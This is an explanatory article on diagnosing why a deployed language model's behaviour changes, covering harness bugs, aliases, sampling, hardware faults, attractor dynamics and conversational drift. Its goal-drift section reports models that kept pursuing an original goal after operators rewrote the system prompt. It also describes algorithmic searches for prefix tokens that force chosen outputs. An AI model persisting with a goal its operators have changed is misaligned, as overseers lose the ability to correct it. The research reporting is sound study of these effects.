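# How to tell why a deployed AI model's behaviour has changed: context, data, updates, software or a hardware fault

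## What is a deployed model made of, and what counts as a change in its behaviour?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it and then deploys it, which means running it on servers that people reach through a chat app, a coding tool or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests). People often report that a deployed model has changed, for example that it has become lazy, refuses more or forgets what they told it ten minutes ago. Sometimes they are right, and the cause may lie in the model itself, the software around it, the text it receives or a defective chip.

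The deployed system that answers a user consists of the hardware, the numbers learned in training, the code that uses them, the product built around that code, and the text assembled for each request. Calling all of this "the model" obscures the fact that different people control these parts and that one part can change while the others stay the same.

### From request to answer

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant why a test fails. The harness, the product code around the model, handles the message first. It adds a system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the product), descriptions of the tools the model may use, the earlier turns of the conversation and anything in stored memory. It also sends settings, such as how much effort the model should put into reasoning. The company can change all of this at any time, and the user can change some of it. In March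 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lowered the default effort in its coding tool Claude Code from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the tool seem frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Most users still kept the new default, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

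The harness produces the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces the next token. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and every model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The context almost always changes from one request to the next, because the user adds to it with each message and a web search may return different pages on different days.

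A router then picks a server and, in some products, the model too. Google's Gemini app can choose a model by the difficulty of the request, and paying users who hit certain limits can continue with a lighter model called Flash-Lite, according to the Czech news article *Google má problém* (Centrum.cz). The provider sets these rules, and users seldom see which server or model was picked. Routing can also make a fault keep affecting the same users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that sent some requests to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a few users had problems throughout while others noticed nothing.

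The serving software groups requests from several users into a batch because a chip gets more work done that way. Which requests share a batch depends on who else is using the service at that moment. The other requests should not affect the answer, but the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, which can change the last digits of the result.

The batch now passes through the weights, the numbers learned in training, which stay fixed while the model answers. Only the provider can change a closed model's weights, but anyone who hosts an open-weight model can retrain it or store its weights at lower precision to save money. Large models do not fit on one chip. Anthropic splits its models over tens of chips or more, and runs them on three makes of hardware (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) that each need their own optimised code. During the pass,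 the chips compute intermediate results for every token in the context. The serving software caches these results so that it need not process the whole text again for each new token. This saves time and, if the cache works properly, does not change the answer. Providers can also keep the cache between requests for as long as they choose, which makes follow-up messages cheaper. OpenAI's *Changelog*, in which the maker of ChatGPT lists changes to its API, records that keeping the cache for 24 hours became the default for most customers in May 2026.

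What comes out is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Two candidate tokens with scores 2 and 1 get probabilities of 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 100%. At exactly zero, software simply picks that token.

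At any higher temperature, the software picks a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after discarding the unlikely ones. Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The software adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end. The provider generally sets the temperature in chat apps, but developers who use an API can often set it themselves.

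### Snapshots and aliases

Users know the weights only by a name. The name may refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, or it may be an alias, which the provider can point at different snapshots. OpenAI's alias chat-latest, for example, points to a model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced the alias in early May 2026 and moved it to a new snapshot on May 28, June 24 and August 6. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes list the May 28 change as an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, which kept its name.

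*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months and reviews the public documentation of nine providers. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a central list of the snapshot each alias currently stood for. Seven of the providers ran both an API and a chatbot, and none of those seven disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using.

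A model name's format doesn't show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. The two are easy to confuse. Abraham and Bucknall give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in one passage but describe the names of that generation as immutable in another.

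Pinning a snapshot fixes the model's weights, but other parts of the system can still change. Anthropic warns that its router, safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and sampling logic may change under a constant model name, and says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a model's behaviour changes but its name doesn't. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by reworking its serving software, without changing the weights. A month later it fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, which converts pictures into a form the model can process, again under the same name. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets a third party confirm which version it is serving, so outsiders have to take such statements on trust. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the randomness within a snapshot but doesn't prevent the provider from replacing the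 snapshot.

### Behaviour as a distribution of answers

Because token selection involves chance, an unchanged system can give different answers to the same request. If a model solves a task in 90% of attempts and a hundred thousand people each try it twice, about a thousand of them will see it fail both times. Some will conclude that the model has got worse, even though these failures are expected from an unchanged model.

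Behaviour therefore has to mean the whole distribution of answers a system might give. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) defines a change in behaviour formally. Let P(y | x) be the probability that a system gives answer y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability at a later date. Behaviour has changed if P and Q differ on any prompt in a chosen set. There are too many possible answers to measure the probability of each one. Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so even the possible 250-token answers are far too numerous to try. Gao and colleagues instead draw samples at both dates and test whether the two samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

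An auditor can avoid some of that sampling in two ways. One is to set the temperature to zero, but this shows only the most probable token at each step, and most users receive sampled answers. The other, which *DiFR* (2025) contrasts with comparing distributions, is to fix the seed (the starting number for the random draws) and compare runs that share it. Ordinary users of a chat app don't have enough control over the sampling to do this.

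Whether a model's behaviour has changed can depend on what counts as the prompt x. A user may count only the message they typed, perhaps with the conversation so far, but the model's input is the full context, including a system prompt the user never sees. If a company rewrites the system prompt, the deployed system answers the same message differently, while the model would still give the old spread of answers to the old context. Both descriptions are correct, and people who argue over whether "the model" changed are often using different definitions of the prompt.

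Gao and colleagues give each prompt x a weight π(x), its share of the requests under study. An input shift is a change in π while P(y | x) stays the same. The answers in a company's logs will then look different in aggregate, although the model would handle any given request as before.

A system's behaviour can change in capability, meaning which tasks it can do, or in manner, meaning the length, tone and format of its answers. Which kind of change an auditor detects depends on what they compare. A test that records only whether each answer passes an automatic check will detect lost capability but miss a new style, while a token-by-token comparison of the text can flag a model whose accuracy has not changed. Refusals are hard to classify because a model that declines a task may still be able to do it. Abraham and Bucknall group a marked change in refusals with the capability shifts that should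 trigger a full safety re-evaluation. For smaller changes in a model's behavioural profile, they ask only for updated documentation.

Changing how a model writes can also change how well it performs. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and to write even less between tool calls. Weeks of internal testing had shown no drop in performance. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and two models each scored 3% lower on one of them. It withdrew the instruction four days after adding it.

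Finally, the people judging the answers can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only pairs of models with fixed versions. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair, against an average of 17.1%. In 2024 the stronger model of a pair won as large a share of the decided votes as before, so voters had become harder to satisfy without changing how they ranked the models. For dated snapshots, we have only the vendor's word that the version was fixed. But the rise also appeared between open-weight models, so secret updates are unlikely to explain all of it. An increase in complaints is therefore a reason to test a model, but it isn't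 enough to show that the model has changed.

### Faults, errors and failures

When a model's behaviour has changed, "something broke" could refer to a failure, an error or a fault. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes the three. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input or condition activates it, and an error can have no effect if the program overwrites the wrong value or never needs it.

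One of the bugs in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem illustrates how a fault leads to an error and then a failure. The fault was a defect in the compiler that translates the model's code into instructions for TPUs. An older workaround had helped hide the defect until late August, when Anthropic rewrote its token-selection code and removed the workaround. The error was that the most probable token was sometimes missing from the list of candidates. The failure occurred when a user received a worse answer as a result. Many errors probably didn't lead to failures, since Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to Anthropic. The company gives this as one reason its evaluations missed the problem.

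These definitions need a notion of correct service, but no specification lists the correct answers to everything a person might ask a chatbot. Avižienis and colleagues recognise that a system can meet its specification and still fail its users because the specification was inadequate, and they accept that deciding whether something is a failure may take judgement.

Engineers also sort hardware faults by how long they last. A permanent fault stays until someone repairs or replaces the part. A transient fault passes, as when radiation flips a stored bit and the next write corrects it. An intermittent fault comes and goes because a lasting weakness in the device shows only under certain conditions, such as heat. Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, to cover both transient physical faults and software bugs that engineers cannot reliably reproduce, because the two look alike.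 The compiler bug, for example, appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size, which operations ran before it, and even whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, as one might expect from a failing chip.

Four kinds of cause run through everything that follows:

- A hardware fault is a physical defect or disturbance that makes a device compute or store something other than what it was designed to. Some such faults raise no error signal, and engineers call the result silent data corruption.
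- A software fault is a mistake in code or configuration, like the misrouting at Anthropic.
- A deliberate change is one the provider meant to make, such as a new snapshot or a shorter answer style.
- A change in data leaves the code and weights alone and alters what reaches them: the conversation, the documents, the search results or the mix of users.

A deliberate change can also be a software fault. Avižienis and colleagues have a category for well-meant decisions, often trade-offs in favour of performance or cost, that people recognise as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. The lower effort setting in Claude Code fits this category. Anthropic chose it on purpose, explained it to users in the product, and later called it "the wrong tradeoff".

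"Drift" has two senses in the literature. Gao and colleagues apply it to any change in an API over time, including changes that follow from retraining or a software update. Others reserve it for gradual, unintended change, the sense in which Chen and colleagues describe their voters' rising standards as drift. Here, "behavioural drift" has the wider sense of any change over time in how a deployed system responds, whatever the cause and whether the change is sudden or gradual, planned or accidental, for better or worse.

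### "It has become forgetful"

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive. The cause was a bug in the harness, and the weights were not involved. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, but the bug cleared it again at every later turn. As a result, the model had less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. The same complaint could have started in any other layer, as these possible causes show.

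| Layer | What could make the system seem forgetful | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Product code drops earlier turns or reasoning | The company that runs the product |
| Context | The conversation has grown so long that an early instruction gets lost in it | The user, and any tool that adds text |
| Routing | Long conversations go to a lighter model | The provider |
| Batch and cache | A bug retrieves outdated intermediate results | The provider |
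| Weights | An alias now points to a snapshot that handles long texts less well | The provider, or the host of an open-weight model |
| Token selection | New sampling settings make repetition more likely | The provider, or a developer using the API |
| Hardware | A defective chip corrupts the results stored for earlier tokens | Nobody by choice; the operator can replace the chip |
| The person judging | The system retains as much as before, and the user has come to expect more | The user |

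## How can behaviour change when nothing is broken and nothing has been updated?

A system can seem to change because an observer has left out part of its state. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, gives the example of an experimenter who releases a pendulum from 30° to one side and records its angle every quarter-second. The readings are 30°, 10° and −24°. To check the last step, the experimenter releases the pendulum from 10°, but a quarter-second later it is at 3° instead of −24°. Nobody has altered the pendulum, but it was already moving when it passed 10° on the first run and started from rest on the second. The experimenter did not record its velocity. Angle and velocity together are enough to predict the next reading.

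Someone who types the same question into a chatbot on two days and gets different answers may be overlooking the earlier conversation or something the product has stored about them.

### States, inputs and parameters

W. Ross Ashby, a doctor who wanted one vocabulary for machines and brains, calls a machine determinate if its present state and its circumstances together fix its next state. The state is whatever list of variables makes this true, and that list can be hard to find. Ashby mentions that rats on controlled diets behaved unpredictably until Gowland Hopkins discovered the importance of vitamins. In *Design for a Brain*, he calls a list that works an "absolute" system.

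Many machines also have a switch or lever that alters what they do. Ashby describes one with four states, a to d, and three switch positions. Each cell gives the next state:

| Present state | Switch at R1 | Switch at R2 | Switch at R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | b | d |
| b | d | a | c |
| c | d | d | d |
| d | b | c | b |

With its switch at R1, a machine that starts in state c moves to d and then to b. If someone then turns the switch to R2, the machine moves from b to a and back to b. "Change" could mean the moves between states, which are the machine's behaviour, or the turn of the switch, which gives it a different way of behaving. Ashby calls the switch setting a parameter and regards the distinction between these two kinds of change as fundamental.

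The machine can behave in two ways even if the switch stays at R2. If it starts in a or b, it alternates between a and b forever, and if it starts in c or d, it alternates between c and d. Anyone who saw one pattern on Monday and the other on Tuesday could easily conclude that someone had turned the switch.

### The equation for a language model

The same idea for a deployed language model fits in one line:

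s(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t), r(t))

- s(t) is the state, meaning what the system carries from one step to the next. It includes the context so far and any stored memory.
- u(t) is the input that arrives at this step, such as a user's message, a web page or the result of a tool.
- r(t) is the random draw that picks a token from the model's probabilities.
- F is the transition rule. The weights, the serving software, the harness and the settings together make up F.

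A step can be one token or one whole turn, and the model's answer is the newest part of the new state. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines the token-by-token version exactly. Its state is a sequence of tokens. At each step, either someone outside supplies a token or the model draws one, and the system appends it to the sequence. At a temperature of zero, the model no longer chooses tokens at random. *Chaos in reason* (2026) uses a shorter equation, H(t+1) = F(H(t)), for the internal vectors that the model computes as it generates text. This equation has no term for new input or chance.

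The harness belongs in F because it determines what happens to the text a model produces. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) makes this point about experiments that feed a model its own output. The experimenter can replace the old text with the new, append the new text or summarise it first, and each choice creates a different system around the same model.

Ashby would count both the user's message and the weights as parameters, because both act on the machine from outside. The equation separates them because messages change at every turn, whereas weights change only when the provider replaces them. As in Ashby's treatment of chance, F determines the probability of each answer, but not which answer the model gives. He writes that nobody can predict the next colour on a roulette wheel, but the probability of red stays the same and is predictable.

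Users rarely see a system's whole state. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* considers a machine with a hidden part that responds to some earlier input. An observer who can see the hidden part can predict the machine's behaviour from its present state, but one who can't has to look back through past inputs. Suppose a user told a chatbot in March to keep its answers short, and the product stored the instruction. By June the user has forgotten and wonders why the answers are so brief. A developer who can read the stored memory would find the reason at once.

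### Four sources of change

If the answers to a question have changed by more than chance can explain, the equation leaves these possibilities:

1. The inputs are different. Users may ask for other things, or a search may return other pages.
2. The system is in a different state when the question arrives, for example because the conversation is longer.
3. F has changed, because someone has altered the weights, the code or the settings.
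4. The system has taken a step that F does not allow, which is what a hardware fault produces.

Even when nothing has broken and nobody has updated anything, different inputs or a different state can change the answers while F stays the same.

The possibilities can also combine. A software bug is part of F, but it may need a particular state to activate it. The Claude Code bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so two people using the same version could disagree about whether anything was wrong and both describe their own sessions correctly.

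Ashby draws a machine as a set of points, with an arrow from each state to the next. He notes that if an experimenter stops the machine and restarts it in a different state, it has moved without following an arrow. A faulty chip that corrupts a number can accidentally have the same effect. The system may then follow the arrows perfectly, but from a state it would not otherwise have reached. If the corrupted number leads to a wrong token, that token stays in the context and influences every later one.

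You can seldom prove from the text alone that this has happened. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token at least a small chance, so a strange word is usually improbable rather than impossible. A permanently defective chip is even harder to distinguish from a change in F, because it may make the same mistake each time the software uses it.

### Why testing cannot visit every state

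A developer cannot rule out surprises by testing every prompt before release. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^10 possible prompts of two tokens and 10^100 of twenty. A billion tests a second for a century would cover about 3 × 10^18 prompts. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a full table of next-token probabilities for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would have about 10^9632 entries, while the model's training data contained only 5 × 10^11 tokens.

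These counts overstate the practical problem, since nearly all possible prompts are gibberish that nobody will type. A tester can instead draw prompts at random from real use. If 10,000 of them produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service with 100 million requests a day could still have almost 30,000 failures daily.

The estimate also holds only for the mix of requests the tester sampled. If people start pasting in whole code repositories, they may reach states nobody tested, and behaviour the model has had since release will look new.

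### A system with two regimes

Since nobody can study every state of a large system, Ashby recommends grouping states into a few classes that suit the purpose. The simplest useful grouping for a chatbot has two classes, one in which it follows instructions well and one in which it has started to repeat itself. The repetition could sustain itself if each repetitive answer stays in the context and makes the next one more likely.

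Suppose every conversation starts in A. At each turn, a conversation in A has a 1% chance of entering B, and a conversation in B has a 0.1% chance of leaving. These numbers are invented. If p(n) is the share of conversations in B after n turns, then

p(n+1) = 0.01 × (1 − p(n)) + 0.999 × p(n)

and, starting from p(0) = 0,

p(n) = (10/11) × (1 − 0.989ⁿ)

B holds in about 4.9% of conversations at turn 5, 38.6% at turn 50 and 81% at turn 200. The share levels off near 91%. F is the same throughout.

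Suppose that nine in ten conversations end after 5 turns and the rest after 50. About 8% of conversations are in B when they end. If long coding sessions become popular and half of all conversations last 50 turns, the figure rises to about 22%. Complaints would probably rise too, and users might naturally suspect a secret update.

Comparing conversations at the same turn avoids this mistake. At turn 5, the share in B is still 4.9%, as before the shift. If an update had raised the chance of entering B from 1% to 1.5% a turn, the share at turn 5 would be 7.3%. But the comparison assumes that people still bring the same kinds of task. If the new users have harder problems, their chance of entering B may be higher from the start.

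The example also assumes that the chance of leaving B doesn't depend on how long a conversation has been there. In a real chatbot, that chance might fall as repetitive text builds up. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* warns about this kind of simplification. If an observer merges the wrong states, the merged state will sometimes lead to one state and sometimes to another, even if the underlying machine is perfectly regular.

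With these numbers, a conversation that enters B stays there for 1,000 turns on average, but a new conversation starts in A. So one user may open a new chat and report that the model is back to normal, while another continues an old chat and reports no improvement.

### Attractors

Regime B is a loose example of an attractor, a set of states that a system tends to enter and then stay in. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. Ashby's machine at R2 has two attractors, one made up of states a and b and the other of states c and d.

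Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, looked for attractors by asking models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. One might expect the wording to wander further and further from the original. Instead the models settled into alternating between two similar sets of wordings, so that each version resembled the one from two rounds before. The researchers measured this with the score

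τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is the edit distance, the amount of editing needed to turn one text into the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. On English sentences GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. By comparison, a direct paraphrase had an edit distance of 0.68, which would correspond to a score of 0.32.

The cycles were hard to break. When the researchers edited 5% of the text after each round, replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Raising the temperature made successive versions differ more, but the cycle persisted until the output became nonsense. It also persisted when the researchers alternated between four models. Alternating models replaces the weights at every step, which changes F a great deal, so even a large change in F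 may not visibly change behaviour.

This is an experimental result without a proof, and some features of the set-up favoured a cycle. In each round, Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle. They also gave the model only the latest version, whereas a chatbot usually receives the earlier turns as well. When they included the previous version and asked for something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps.

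*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary conversation. Seven models debated 20 controversial topics, either with a copy of themselves or with another model. Models that talked to their own copies settled into habits that differed from model to model but did not depend on the topic. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own traits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. A company's AI agent could therefore change style because the agent it is talking to is a different model.

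Wang and colleagues found cycles that several models shared, whereas Ko and Geiping found attractors specific to each model. The tasks may explain the difference, since a paraphrase has to preserve the original meaning and so leaves less room for a model's own tendencies than an open debate does. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* uses the term "attractor" without claiming that such loops are smooth dynamical systems in the strict mathematical sense.

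### Does a model ever leave an attractor?

Zekri and colleagues prove a theorem that bears on how long an attractor can last. They treat a language model as a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present state, with fixed probabilities. A model that has T possible tokens and can read at most K of them at a time has a finite number of possible states, roughly T^K. They prove that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution. If the model generates text for long enough, the probability of finding it in any given state settles at a value that does not depend on the prompt. In the two-regime example, the probability of finding it in B settles at 91%, and would do so even if every conversation had started in B.

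The theorem applies to a model with fixed weights that generates text for ever, receives no further input and drops the oldest token once its window is full. Every token must also always have a nonzero probability. Real conversations break these conditions, since users keep adding text, answers end, and many providers exclude the least likely tokens. The result can also fail at a temperature of zero, where the model picks tokens without randomness. Ashby's machine at R2 has no randomness either, and it never gets from a to c.

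Even if the conditions hold, the process can take a very long time to reach its stationary distribution. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model with two possible tokens and a context window of three. The model took about 300 steps to reach its stationary distribution at a temperature of 1 and 30 at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0.2, it still had not reached it after a million steps.

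For a full-sized model the guarantee is practically empty. The theorem says that after n tokens the remaining error in each probability is at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows of text so far, and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to any other in K tokens. The probabilities of reaching all T^K windows add up to 1, so the smallest cannot exceed 1/T^K. With 100,000 tokens and a window of only 20, ε is at most 10^−100. After 10^99 windows the bound would still be above 0.8. The true error might shrink much faster than the bound, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that a model will forget how a real conversation began.

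### Reachability

Besides attractors, which are the states a system tends towards, control theorists study the states someone can steer it to. Bhargava and colleagues call an output reachable from a given state if some input makes the model produce it.

Their theorem covers a single self-attention layer, the part of the network in which the internal vectors for different tokens exchange information. It considers k added tokens and assumes a limit on the size of their vectors. Without the added tokens, the layer's output may point partly in a different direction from the desired output. If this misaligned part is larger than k × γ, where γ depends on the layer's weights, the existing text and the size limit, no choice of k added tokens can produce the desired output. The threshold grows with k, so adding more tokens leaves fewer outputs out of reach. The theorem shows only that some outputs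 are unreachable for one layer, not what a complete model can be made to say.

The researchers ran experiments on three complete models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took short passages from Wikipedia and used search algorithms to look for up to ten tokens that, when put in front of a passage, would make a chosen token the model's top choice for the next one.

| Token the researchers aimed for | How often they succeeded |
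|---|---|
| The token that actually came next in the passage | At least 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely | At least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking (Falcon-7b only) | 46% |

In some cases, adding four or fewer tokens made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. The true rates could be higher, because a search can miss a prompt that would have worked.

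A few words in a system prompt can therefore change the top answer to a question without any change to F. But the experiments are weak evidence of how often this happens by accident, because algorithms chose the added tokens for their effect and ordinary users would rarely type the same ones. The models also date from 2023, and the tests covered only one token of output.

Steering a whole conversation seems to be harder. *GenCtrl* (2026) extends the definitions to dialogues and estimates what users can reach from many starting states. It finds that current models are rarely controllable, even on simple tasks. The two findings are compatible, since someone may be able to force one unlikely word without being able to guide a dialogue to a chosen result from whatever state it is in.

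### Where does the system end?

One objection to this approach is that the line between state and rule is arbitrary. Ashby (1947) showed that if a variable stays constant for a while, an observer can treat it as part of the rule, and when it takes a new value, the other variables appear to follow a new rule. An observer can also move parts of the rule into the state. If the weights count as part of the state, installing a new snapshot is a change of state, and F includes only the rules of the computer that runs everything. "Only the state has changed" is then true of every update, so it doesn't explain why behaviour changed in any particular case.

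The notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* recounts a related argument from a 1962 paper by Ashby. If a system's rule seems to depend on the system's present state, the observer has misidentified the rule, and the actual rule never changes.

Ashby accepted that a system's boundary depends on the observer. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* he warns that "the system" is ambiguous, and that two observers tracking different variables can make statements that sound contradictory but are both true. The same thing happens when people dispute whether "the model" has changed after a company rewrites its system prompt.

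The most useful boundary between state and rule depends on what an operator can reset. A chat user can open a new conversation and, in some products, delete the stored memory. For that user, the conversation and the memory are the state, and everything else belongs to F. The company that runs the product can also restore an old system prompt. The provider can go back to an earlier snapshot, undo a software release or move the work to another chip. If resetting one of these while everything else stays the same brings back the old distribution of answers, the operator knows where the difference lay, and it matters little whether to call it state or rule.

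No one controls the contents of the web or the habits of users. A successful reset can also mislead, because it shows where a problem was stored but not how it got there. Starting a new conversation clears the problem whether it came from a wrong token left by a faulty chip or a confusing instruction from the user. It can also hide the effect of an update that made regime B more likely, since every new conversation starts in A. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to rerun the old conversation and swap one part of the system at a time.

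## What happens when only the conversation, the users or the connected data change?

In most of the experiments below, researchers kept the model's weights and software fixed and changed only what it read, to measure the effect of the text alone. That effect can be large. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 97% of a set of coding tasks when it received all the requirements in one message, but 73% when it received them over several messages.

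### How early instructions lose influence

A system prompt comes at the start of the context, and the conversation adds text after it. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether a model keeps following its system prompt as the conversation grows. They let two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French. At every round they also asked one copy a test question and used a short program to check whether the reply still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, the model followed its own system prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow its partner's system prompt, although it had seen only the partner's messages and not the prompt itself.

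The researchers suspected the attention mechanism. When a model computes the next token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to 1. The share that falls on the system prompt is

A(t) = Σᵢ αₜ,ᵢ, summed over the tokens i of the system prompt

where αₜ,ᵢ is the weight on token i when the text is t tokens long. In a smaller model of the same family, A(t) stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Kenneth Li and colleagues present this "attention decay" as a hypothesis, since they had shown only that the two effects occur together.

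Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether distance from the instruction is enough to cause such drift. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, but told the model to pursue profit first and return to the goal once the fund reached a certain size. One of their drift scores is the drop in the share of the budget going into suitable stocks, compared with an undisturbed run, so a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 trading quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still kept almost perfectly to its goal after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens.

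The researchers then replaced the profit phase with one user message of the same length that repeated a single token, and nearly all the drift scores were much lower. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of such replies. Examples of earlier behaviour therefore seem to matter more than distance, although Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The experiment also doesn't rule out attention decay, because the filler text was a single turn and the 2024 study found that attention to the system prompt dropped from turn to turn.

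Newer models do much better in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B the goal of maximising profit, and sent them news and emails that pushed towards lower emissions. The models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally carried on in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant across all the stock-trading experiments. The takeover test used a single GPT-4o mini transcript and ten runs per model, so the ranking of the models may not hold elsewhere. The test does show that the same weights can appear reliable or unreliable depending on what is already in the context.

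Menon and colleagues also edited the system prompt halfway through a run to ask for the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the original goal. A company that rewrites its system prompt may therefore see the effect in new conversations but not in those already under way.

### How the model's own answers become evidence

The model writes most of the text in a long chat, so a wrong guess in an early answer can shape later ones.

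Laban and colleagues built their experiment around this situation. One of their tasks is a school problem about a boy who wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the single-message version, the model receives the whole problem. In the gradual version, it is first given only the question of when the boy will be ready, and a second model, which plays the user, adds at most one fact per turn. The researchers prepared 600 such tasks, including code, maths, database queries and summaries, and ran each version of each task ten times on each of 15 models.

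Performance in the gradual version was 39% lower on average. A control condition listed the same fragments in one message, and performance was 95% of the original, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models tended to propose a full solution before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep relying on their earlier attempts.

The researchers measured a model's best performance separately from its consistency. For each task, they defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the gradual version, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. To a user, this inconsistency can look like an intermittent fault. Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 in the single-message version, but about 30 points remained in the gradual version,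 even when the simulated user also ran at zero. Small differences in an early turn probably grow as later turns build on them.

Real users rarely reveal one fact at a time, and the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Later work has reproduced the effect, though its size varies. *Found in Conversation* (2026) measured a drop of at least 31% in its baseline models before further training. That training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss, so the effect depends on a model's particular weights and developers can reduce it. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) gave ten models questions that require several facts to answer, and found a loss of 17% when the models worked from memory. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They found that the loss depends strongly on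 the task and the model, and that a good score on single messages does not predict a small loss.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* also measures how much of the problem comes from the model's own earlier answers. The researchers took finished conversations, replaced every answer before the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write the final answer again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by only 0.027 over 2,973 conversations and by 0.069 in a controlled subset of 264. The gain was almost the same, at 0.068, when the researchers repeated the placeholder until it was as long as the original answer, so a shorter context doesn't explain the improvement.

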